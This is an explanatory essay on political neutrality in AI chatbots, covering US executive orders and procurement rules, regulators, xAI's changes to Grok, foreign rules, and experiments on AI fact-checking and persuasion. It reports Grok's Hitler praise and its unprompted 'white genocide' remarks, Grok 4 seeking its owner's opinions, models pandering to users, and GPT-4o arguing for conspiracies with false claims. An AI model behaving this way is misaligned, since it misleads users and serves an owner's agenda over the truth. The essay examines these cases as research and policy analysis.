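The experts whom Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed first classify the user's request and then apply a standard of neutrality that suits it, rather than using a single definition. If a user asks for the case for one side, a neutral model writes it, and refusing is a failure. If a question contains a false or insulting premise, the model should correct the premise without overcorrecting. A question about what should be done calls for a balanced answer that doesn't steer the reader. On factual matters, treating a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one counts as bias, and so does calling an issue "nuanced" to disguise a one-sided reply.

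Applying each standard to a different kind of request removes much of the conflict between them. Mirrored requests are a good test of essays that users ask for, coverage of competing views suits value questions, and evidence suits factual ones. None of these standards requires a model to treat the midpoint as correct.

Sorting questions into facts and values works less well for mixed questions, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. If a grader treats the whole question as one of values, it may reward a model for presenting a bad estimate of job losses as one side's opinion. If it treats the question as factual, it may accept a verdict on the trade-off that no evidence supports. A grader would do better to apply the evidence standard to the factual part of the reply and the coverage standard to the rest.

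## Pressure from governments, parties and owners

A company that chose a sensible standard of even-handedness could still come under pressure to change its model's answers. In the United States, Republicans complain that developers have given their models left-wing opinions, while Democrats complain that the Trump administration and Elon Musk are pushing models to the right.

### The order against "woke AI"

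On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, which the government published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
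- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order gives three examples of bias but doesn't name the models. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third answered that nobody should "misgender" a person, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two would fail most of the standards of even-handedness, because the pictures were factually wrong and the refusal treated requests that differed only in race unequally. The answer about misgendering was a moral verdict, but few people in either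 party would defend it.

The order's definition of DEI goes well beyond these examples. It includes the suppression of facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order names no right-wing dogma, although its ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides.

The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But a company that sells one model to everybody may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain a separate one for the government.

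### What contractors have to show

In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order. The memorandum repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. National security systems are exempt, though the office encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

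Every vendor of a language model must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, its content filters, or results from tests with paired political prompts. It can also ask whether the company changed the model to comply with the rules of any other government, which would include a US state. The memorandum sets no minimum score, so a vendor mostly has to describe its model rather than prove its neutrality.

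The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble writing the principles into a contract. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained both principles and restored the reference to DEI. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version, after two rounds of comments, left out most of the wording on neutrality.

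| | March 2026 draft | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthful answers | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factually, and a duty to acknowledge uncertainty |
| Neutrality | No ideological dogmas or intentional partisan judgments | Mostly gone, though contractors must supply related documents on request |
| Government tests | For bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things | The same |
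| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays at most 25% of the affected order |

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause took effect on 19 October and covers chatbots, agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature. Under the clause, a contractor that lost a $2 million order for cause would owe at most $500,000 in decommissioning costs.

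Contractors had told GSA that they could not promise neutrality. Many of them resell or operate models that other companies built, and an industry coalition said such firms cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable the requirement had been (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

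The Pentagon kept the principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memo of 20 October in which the Pentagon calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language for enforcing the principles. Pentagon branches may adapt the language to the risk of each purchase. A company could therefore sell the same model to the Pentagon under a neutrality requirement and through GSA without most of that requirement.

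The administration took its harshest action against an AI company early in 2026, when it cut Anthropic out of federal contracts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that his department's AI "will not be woke", but the underlying dispute was over autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to the political scientist Andrew Hall in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official said in September that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, even though the commerce secretary had suggested that the company and Trump were "in tune". The case is therefore little evidence of what happens to a company whose model gives unwelcome political answers, but it showed other companies how much business they could lose.

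### Regulators and state attorneys general

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on AI. The FTC argues that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim for the truth, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), this would apply even if the company was trying to obey a state law. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the proposal follows from a second executive order, which Trump signed in December 2025.

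The FTC's main example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the agency, the original act made companies responsible for avoiding outputs with a disparate impact on different groups, and the revised one can hold them liable when their customers' use of a model has discriminatory results. The FTC (2026) says the law "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' outputs.

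The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, rejects the proposal's premise. It argues in its comment that developers cannot finish training a useful model without making choices that reflect human values, so there is no purely factual stage for ideology to corrupt (EFF, 2026). EFF is right about training, but that does not excuse every choice. Training a model to be polite and training it to misreport crime figures both involve value judgments, but only the second misleads people about the facts.

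Missouri had already made a similar argument about deception. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then its Republican attorney general, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey thought Trump's record, including the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, made the ranking plainly false. But a ranking depends on which acts count and how much each matters, so a model that put Trump first would also have given a verdict. A balanced answer would have described each president's record and left out the ranking.

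Not every state investigation is about politics. A coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, and the subjects listed in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) include advertising, health data, children and sycophancy (a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear), but not political slant.

### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance gave the broadest version of the Republican complaint in a speech at Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are "extremely secular" and "extremely progressive", and will build their worldview into every answer unless they are held accountable. webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) quotes the speech at length. *Vance warns of political bias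 in AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he presented the problem as a threat to free speech.

Vance's evidence was that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. In this example, a model changed a product rather than answering a political question, though a homeowner who wanted to describe a burglar would have good reason to complain. Studies of perceived slant support his claim better, since readers in both parties thought most models leaned left, but they do not show that anyone put the slant there on purpose.

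Vance also asked whom these machines answer to. If they answer to the government, their politics might have to change whenever the presidency changes parties.

### The complaints from the left

Democrats object to the government judging chatbots' opinions at all. After Trump signed the order, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the heads of leading AI companies and urged them to resist it. He argued that officials violate the First Amendment when they use their power to change what a chatbot says, even if the chatbot is biased.

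Critics also expect the order to tilt models to the right. It singles out one side's ideas, and a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid anything an official might call DEI. Such a company might remove a sound finding about discrimination without anyone asking it to.

Civil liberties groups have similar worries about GSA's final clause, although they prefer it to the drafts. Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", and that an agency could use the label to reject a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the clause still left an administration some room to push its agenda, but much less than before. The danger exists whichever party is in power, since a Democratic administration could use the same clause to test for conservative opinions.

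Democrats have made demands too. Markey's 2024 AI Civil Rights Act would prohibit discrimination by algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing and credit, and require independent audits. The bill deals more with decisions than with conversation, but it would give companies a legal reason to adjust their models' outputs, which is what the FTC objects to in Colorado.

Grok has drawn the most specific complaints. In August 2024 five secretaries of state, four of them Democrats, wrote to Musk because Grok was falsely telling people that the deadline to change the presidential ballot had passed in nine states. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon awarded Musk's company xAI a contract worth up to $200 million after Grok posted antisemitic messages. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) mocked Vance for exempting "the one guy who's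 been caught doing it" from suspicion.

### What xAI did to Grok

Musk has been open about wanting different answers from Grok. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this objectively false, accused Grok of parroting the established media, and said he was working on it.

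xAI edited Grok's standing instructions several times in 2025, and some of the results are well documented.

| When | Change | What Grok did | What xAI did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Its visible reasoning mentioned the instruction when a user asked who spread the most disinformation on X | Removed the instruction and blamed an employee |
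| May | An instruction to give a particular answer on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects | Called the change unauthorised, reversed it and began publishing Grok's instructions |
| July | An instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Removed the instruction, deleted posts and apologised |

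In its apology, xAI gave a different cause for the July episode. It said an update had accidentally restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and one telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. On either account, a few sentences of instructions were enough to produce answers that nobody at xAI says the company wanted.

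A model can also follow its owner's opinions without being told to. Days later, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model could identify the company that made it and looked for that company's views when users asked for its opinion. The company then told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on what Musk or xAI had said. This behaviour is harder to guard against than a slanted instruction because publishing the model's instructions would not have revealed it.

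### China and India

China's rules prescribe political content directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to subvert state power. A technical standard from February 2024 explains how to test for this. A company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a company cannot satisfy the standard by having its chatbot avoid politics.

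The American order differs in that it covers only what the government buys and does not list forbidden answers. But its definition of DEI names ideas that count against a model, so the second difference is one of degree.

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that people had accused him of policies that some experts characterised as fascist, but gave more guarded answers when asked the same about Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister in India, said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google said that it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics. The next month the Indian government told companies to get permission before releasing undertested models, but it withdrew the requirement two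 weeks later.

Gemini had attributed the opinion to others, much as Caulfield recommends, but this did not protect Google. The complaint about unequal treatment was reasonable, and Google could have addressed it by answering all three questions the same way. That would not have satisfied a minister who objects to hearing the accusation at all.

### When truth-seeking and neutrality conflict

Suppose an official asks a model whether large American employers discriminate against black job applicants. For *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies. Applications with distinctively black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a reply than those with distinctively white names.

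The truth-seeking principle requires the model to report this finding. But the order's definition of DEI includes incorporating the concept of systemic racism, and the study has "systemic discrimination" in its title, so an official could decide that the answer breaks the neutrality principle. An official could decide the same if the model left the finding out, because the definition also includes suppressing facts about race.

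A careful model can avoid most of the conflict by giving the figure, attributing the word "systemic" to the researchers, and adding that the jobs were entry-level ones at very large companies, so the gap may differ elsewhere. It should report just as readily that the same study found no significant average difference between male and female applicants, a result some people on the left would find unwelcome. A balanced answer is better suited to the separate question of whether the government should do anything about the gap.

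If an official still objects, the agency makes the first decision. Under M-26-04, staff can report answers they think break the principles, and the agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. GSA can run its own automated tests. Under its March draft, the government did not have to show contractors the questions or the scoring, so a company would have to guess what it had done wrong. A company could contest a termination, but it might find it easier to make its model vaguer about race.

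Hall thinks the government may set ground rules but should not judge particular answers, because that leads to state control of information. He would leave the judging to independent experts, as Goldfarb and colleagues would. He advises Forum AI, but the argument holds whichever independent experts do the judging.

### Can a company satisfy everyone?

Many of the demands are compatible. A company could publish its model's standing instructions and train the model to treat requests alike when they differ only in which political side they favor, and to report evidence accurately whichever side the evidence helps. These steps are roughly what the executive order calls for, and they would also address much of the criticism of Grok.

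Even the FTC and Colorado may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model ranks women lower for reasons unrelated to the work. The FTC might call a secret correction deceptive, while Colorado might hold the company liable if it does nothing. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that, under the FTC's proposal, a company can avoid deception by repeatedly and conspicuously disclosing that its system puts other objectives first. A company that disclosed its correction this way could perhaps comply with both. A chatbot that answers factual questions needs this compromise less, because it can report a difference between groups without anyone losing a job.

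No answer about systemic racism will satisfy both an official who regards the concept as dogma and a reader who thinks it obviously true, if each wants the model to agree with them. A company can still treat both people equally. The same conflict arises over Bailey's ranking of presidents.

### Has the pressure changed any answers?

Owners can certainly change a model's answers, though not precisely. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported the results in September 2025. By July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. Also in July, Grok named misinformation as a leading threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next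 day Grok instead named low birth rates, which Musk often posts about.

Complaints have also changed answers when a model was clearly wrong. After the secretaries of state wrote to Musk, Grok began sending people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website. In February 2024, after public criticism, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it fixed the historical errors that Trump's order later mentioned.

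The effect of the order is much less clear. Brookings found that Grok had moved right but that the other mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias within four months of the order, possibly in response to it. But OpenAI had rewritten its rules to discourage refusals in February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order, and a company that wants conservative customers has its own reasons to seem fair. A lawsuit, rather than the order, led Meta to agree in an August 2025 settlement to take advice on political bias from the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the Capitol riot.

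One could test the order's effect by asking a company's government and public models the same questions before and after the company signs a contract with the new terms. If the order only makes models more accurate, their answers should move towards the evidence whether the facts favour the left or the right.

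## What AI verdicts do to belief and trust

People can change their minds because of an answer they dislike, or ignore one they tolerate. If enough people did the first, a model could displease many of its users and still be a common source of truth, so ratings alone don't show how much its answers influence what people believe.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

On X, anyone can reply to a post, tag Grok and ask "is this true?", and Grok answers publicly underneath. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reports that on one day, users asked whether heating and cooling companies mark up refrigerant by 1,000–2,000% (true) and whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030 (false). Indicator reports that "is this true?" was the most common message in Grok's first six months on the platform. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), the source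 of the agreement figures quoted earlier, found that 7.6% of interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X were fact-checking requests, most of them about politics, economics and current events.

Grok often tells people who doubt a post that it is true. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) collected about 48,000 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. Some users must have found this unwelcome, though not everyone who asks wants to know. A model classified 24% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some of those users were probably mocking the poster. The poster, who didn't ask for a verdict, has the most reason to dislike a "false" one.

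X also has Community Notes, which are corrections written by volunteers and displayed if raters with different outlooks find them helpful. Only 3.3% of the questioned posts displayed a note. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok, which usually answered in about a minute. Computer programs now write some of the notes, and Columbia Journalism Review found that human raters judged those helpful about as often as notes by people. This is modest evidence that people who disagree politically can accept the same AI correction.

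Grok's accuracy looks better in newer data. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 version of the Renault study, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Their low agreement suggests that many of the posts are hard to label true or false. Breaking news is even harder to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers.

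Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts than Democrats'. Grok and Perplexity both rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often, as do professional fact-checkers and panels of laypeople. Republicans who used Grok therefore had more reason than Democrats to resent its verdicts, yet they remained its main users for fact-checks during the study, which ended in September 2025.

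That is some evidence against the claim that unwelcome verdicts drive most people away. But a total doesn't show whether some people asked once, disliked the answer and never asked again, while newcomers took their place. Since the requests are public, a researcher could follow individual accounts and check whether people ask less often after an unwelcome verdict than after a welcome one.

### Do readers believe the verdicts?

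The records from X do not show whether anyone believed Grok, so Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a model's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers disclosed which model had written the fact-check, Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's but not to Perplexity's. So a model's reputation seems to matter, which the earlier studies of anonymous answers could not test.

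*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested openly slanted chatbots. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. One chatbot took a left-leaning perspective and searched left-leaning outlets, and the other did the same from the right. Both also consulted fact-checking sites where they could. In the first experiment, everyone used both chatbots. In the second, people chose one, and 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives chose the one that matched their politics.

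| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People generally followed the verdict even when the chatbot seemed to be on the other political side, though politics made a small difference. In the first experiment, a chatbot that seemed politically distant from the reader raised trust in true headlines less when the headlines were politically distant too. In the second, trust in false headlines fell less when they suited the reader's side.

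The table also shows that people followed wrong verdicts, so their willingness to accept a verdict is an advantage only if the model is usually right. Based on the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that labeled 90% of true headlines correctly and called the rest false would raise average trust in true headlines by about 0.74 points. A chatbot that was right half the time would leave average trust almost unchanged, because a wrong verdict lowers trust by about as much as a correct one raises it. The slanted chatbots were right about 80–91% of the time, partly because He and colleagues built them for fact-checking.

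Participants had to question the chatbot before they could rate a headline again, and they gave the second rating within minutes. Some may have repeated what the chatbot had just told them. The experiment cannot show whether they believed it a month later, or whether a conservative who kept using the left-wing chatbot would eventually stop listening to it.

### Arguing against beliefs people already hold

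*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested beliefs that people already held, which are harder to give up than a headline they have just read. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed something unrelated.

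On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect had not significantly faded when researchers questioned participants from the first study again after ten days and two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the study's data, which left 2,044 people in the main analyses. The corrected results still show a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

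The dialogues reduced belief even though many psychologists had thought, before this study, that believers wanted their theories to be true and would resist any evidence. Belief in politically charged theories also fell, by 10.6 points in the case of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The dialogues worked even on people with very little trust in AI, for whom the estimated reduction ranged from about 7 to 14 points. But among participants who considered the theory most important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points. And in the first study, only 27% of those who talked to the AI about their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards believing it.

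The effect also doesn't seem to depend on people regarding AI as impartial. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases, and the label made no significant difference. Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience. The full title of a later experiment, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, adds "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", so the label may even make chatbots less persuasive on some subjects.

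In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, about 43% of people who thought they were talking to an AI dropped out before the end, compared with 48% of those who thought they were talking to an expert. Many people abandon online surveys out of boredom, so these figures don't show that the arguments annoyed anyone. But the effect on the public may be smaller than the effect on those who finished. If 45% of people leave and none of them changes their mind, a 10-point fall in belief among those who stay is only a 5.5-point fall among everyone who started.

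A model has less information about an event that has just happened. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran their dialogues within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants' belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points in each experiment compared with an irrelevant conversation, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts. Republicans initially believed the theories more strongly, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in the dialogue's effect.

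Because little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than usual and more on asking questions and urging people not to draw conclusions yet. This approach suits contested questions with little evidence so far, and a model can take it without giving a verdict. The results a month or two later were mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the model were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second. But people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

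These experiments show that patient argument can change a belief someone is attached to, at least among people willing to listen to it. Participants had a single conversation and were followed for two months at most, whereas a regular user may read hundreds of a model's verdicts. Most conspiracy theories also concern facts, so the results are weak evidence about value questions.

### Are the more persuasive messages less accurate?

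The same skill can also persuade people of false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. The third also used the ordinary version, but the model was told to use only accurate arguments. The table shows the change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of the model's checkable claims that another AI system rated clearly false.

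| Study | Belief after arguing against | Belief after arguing for | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary version | −12.9 | +11.9 | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 4.0% | 5.9% |

When the model could lie, it was about as persuasive when promoting the theories as when refuting them, although nearly all the theories were false. Telling it to be accurate cut its power to promote them by about two-thirds but had little effect on its power to refute them. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to promote the theories. In the first two studies, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

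In the first study, hearing the model argue against their theory did not lower participants' trust in AI on average. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.37 after the model argued against a participant's theory and by 0.52 after it argued for it. People still preferred to hear support for an idea they found plausible, and rated those arguments as stronger. But these participants had started out unsure, so the contradiction was mild. The study also had no group that talked with the model about something else, so the rise in trust may reflect any reasonably pleasant conversation with a chatbot.

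Research on ordinary political issues has found a similar tension between persuasion and accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Both worked mainly by getting models to make more factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later. The effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted much better, perhaps because people keep hearing both sides of a current political debate.

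Voters also shift a little when a chatbot argues for the candidate they oppose. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US election, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. A change that small would alter few votes, but it is evidence against the idea that people simply reject political arguments they dislike.

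A company that rewarded its model for changing minds would therefore risk making it less accurate. Rewarding it for pleasing people could instead teach it to tell them what they are inclined to believe, since participants in the conspiracy study gave better ratings to the model that did this.

### Do chatbots pull people towards the centre?

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that social media is populist and polarising and that AI may be the opposite. He found that the main chatbots move people away from extreme positions. His article supports the theory that models restore some of the influence experts have lost. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* adds that chatbots' answers cluster around mainstream interpretations of political and social issues, partly because models learn so much from sources such as Wikipedia.

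According to Language Log, Burn-Murdoch's data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey of Americans' political opinions. The survey can show where the public stands, and comparing a chatbot's answers with it can show how far they are from each group's views. If a voter on the far right asks Grok about immigration and gets a centre-right answer, that answer is closer to the centre than her own view, but the comparison doesn't show whether she changes her mind. She might be persuaded, ignore the answer, or decide not to trust Grok.

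Some people do react in the last way. MediaCat quotes an X user who was angry that Grok would not acknowledge an "ongoing White erasure problem". The user wrote that nothing had been "more radicalizing" than finding that the supposedly right-wing AI had guardrails. One complaint doesn't show how common this reaction is, but it fits the distrust claim, and an average shift towards the centre could easily hide such reactions.

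As contrary evidence, the Language Log post links to a Psychology Today article by Marlynn Wei about "AI psychosis", a label for cases in which chatbots seem to reinforce people's delusions. Such cases don't show what happens to most users, but they are a reason to doubt that months of intimate conversation with a chatbot affect people in the same way as one exchange. A reader commented on the post that users can steer what a model writes. In *AI Pandering*, chatbots moved towards the views of automated users in most conversations. A model could therefore give moderate answers to people who ask neutral questions and drift towards the views of those who argue with it.

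MediaCat also doubts that chatbots will displace social media, where people look for status and belonging as well as information. It cites Cass Sunstein's argument that like-minded groups tend to settle on more extreme positions even without an algorithm. Someone who gets a moderate answer from ChatGPT may then discuss it with friends who think it is nonsense.

### Comparing a chatbot with a citizens' discussion

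Even if chatbots pull people towards the centre, this is not obviously good, because the centre may be wrong. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a better standard, the deliberative poll. A random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups and questions competing experts, stating their opinions before and after. People who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that this is a fair way to move it.

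Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 people discuss them with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. A quarter of the participants instead talked to the model about travel. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone, so the conversations were closer to ordinary use than those in most persuasion experiments.

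About 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. The average participant's rating of a political proposal moved by 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale, though part of that is noise, because people seldom give exactly the same rating twice. Where the earlier polls had shifted average opinion on a proposal, the chatbots tended to shift it in the same direction. The researchers found no such pattern among people who talked about travel.

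The deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points, while the chatbots left it essentially unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may flatter their users, whereas a stranger from the other party is more likely to push back, but they did not test this. People seem to have absorbed some of the arguments that a good discussion would have given them without moving closer to their opponents. Ideally, a source shared by both parties would inform people and also bring their opinions closer together.

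Under this standard, a model could also score worse for doing better than a deliberative poll, for example by mentioning an important fact that the briefing material left out. The comparison leaves out some of the hardest subjects. Half the twelve topics were about chatbots themselves, and the researchers excluded immigration because too much had changed since the poll. They chose questions about policy details, such as tax and energy, on which people may be more willing to change their minds than on abortion.

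The six models had very similar effects on opinion, even though participants liked some much better than others. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but it changed their opinions about as much. People can evidently learn from a chatbot they don't much like, but participants in the experiment could not switch to another one. At home, someone who found GPT-5 tiresome could stop using it, and then its later answers would not affect her.
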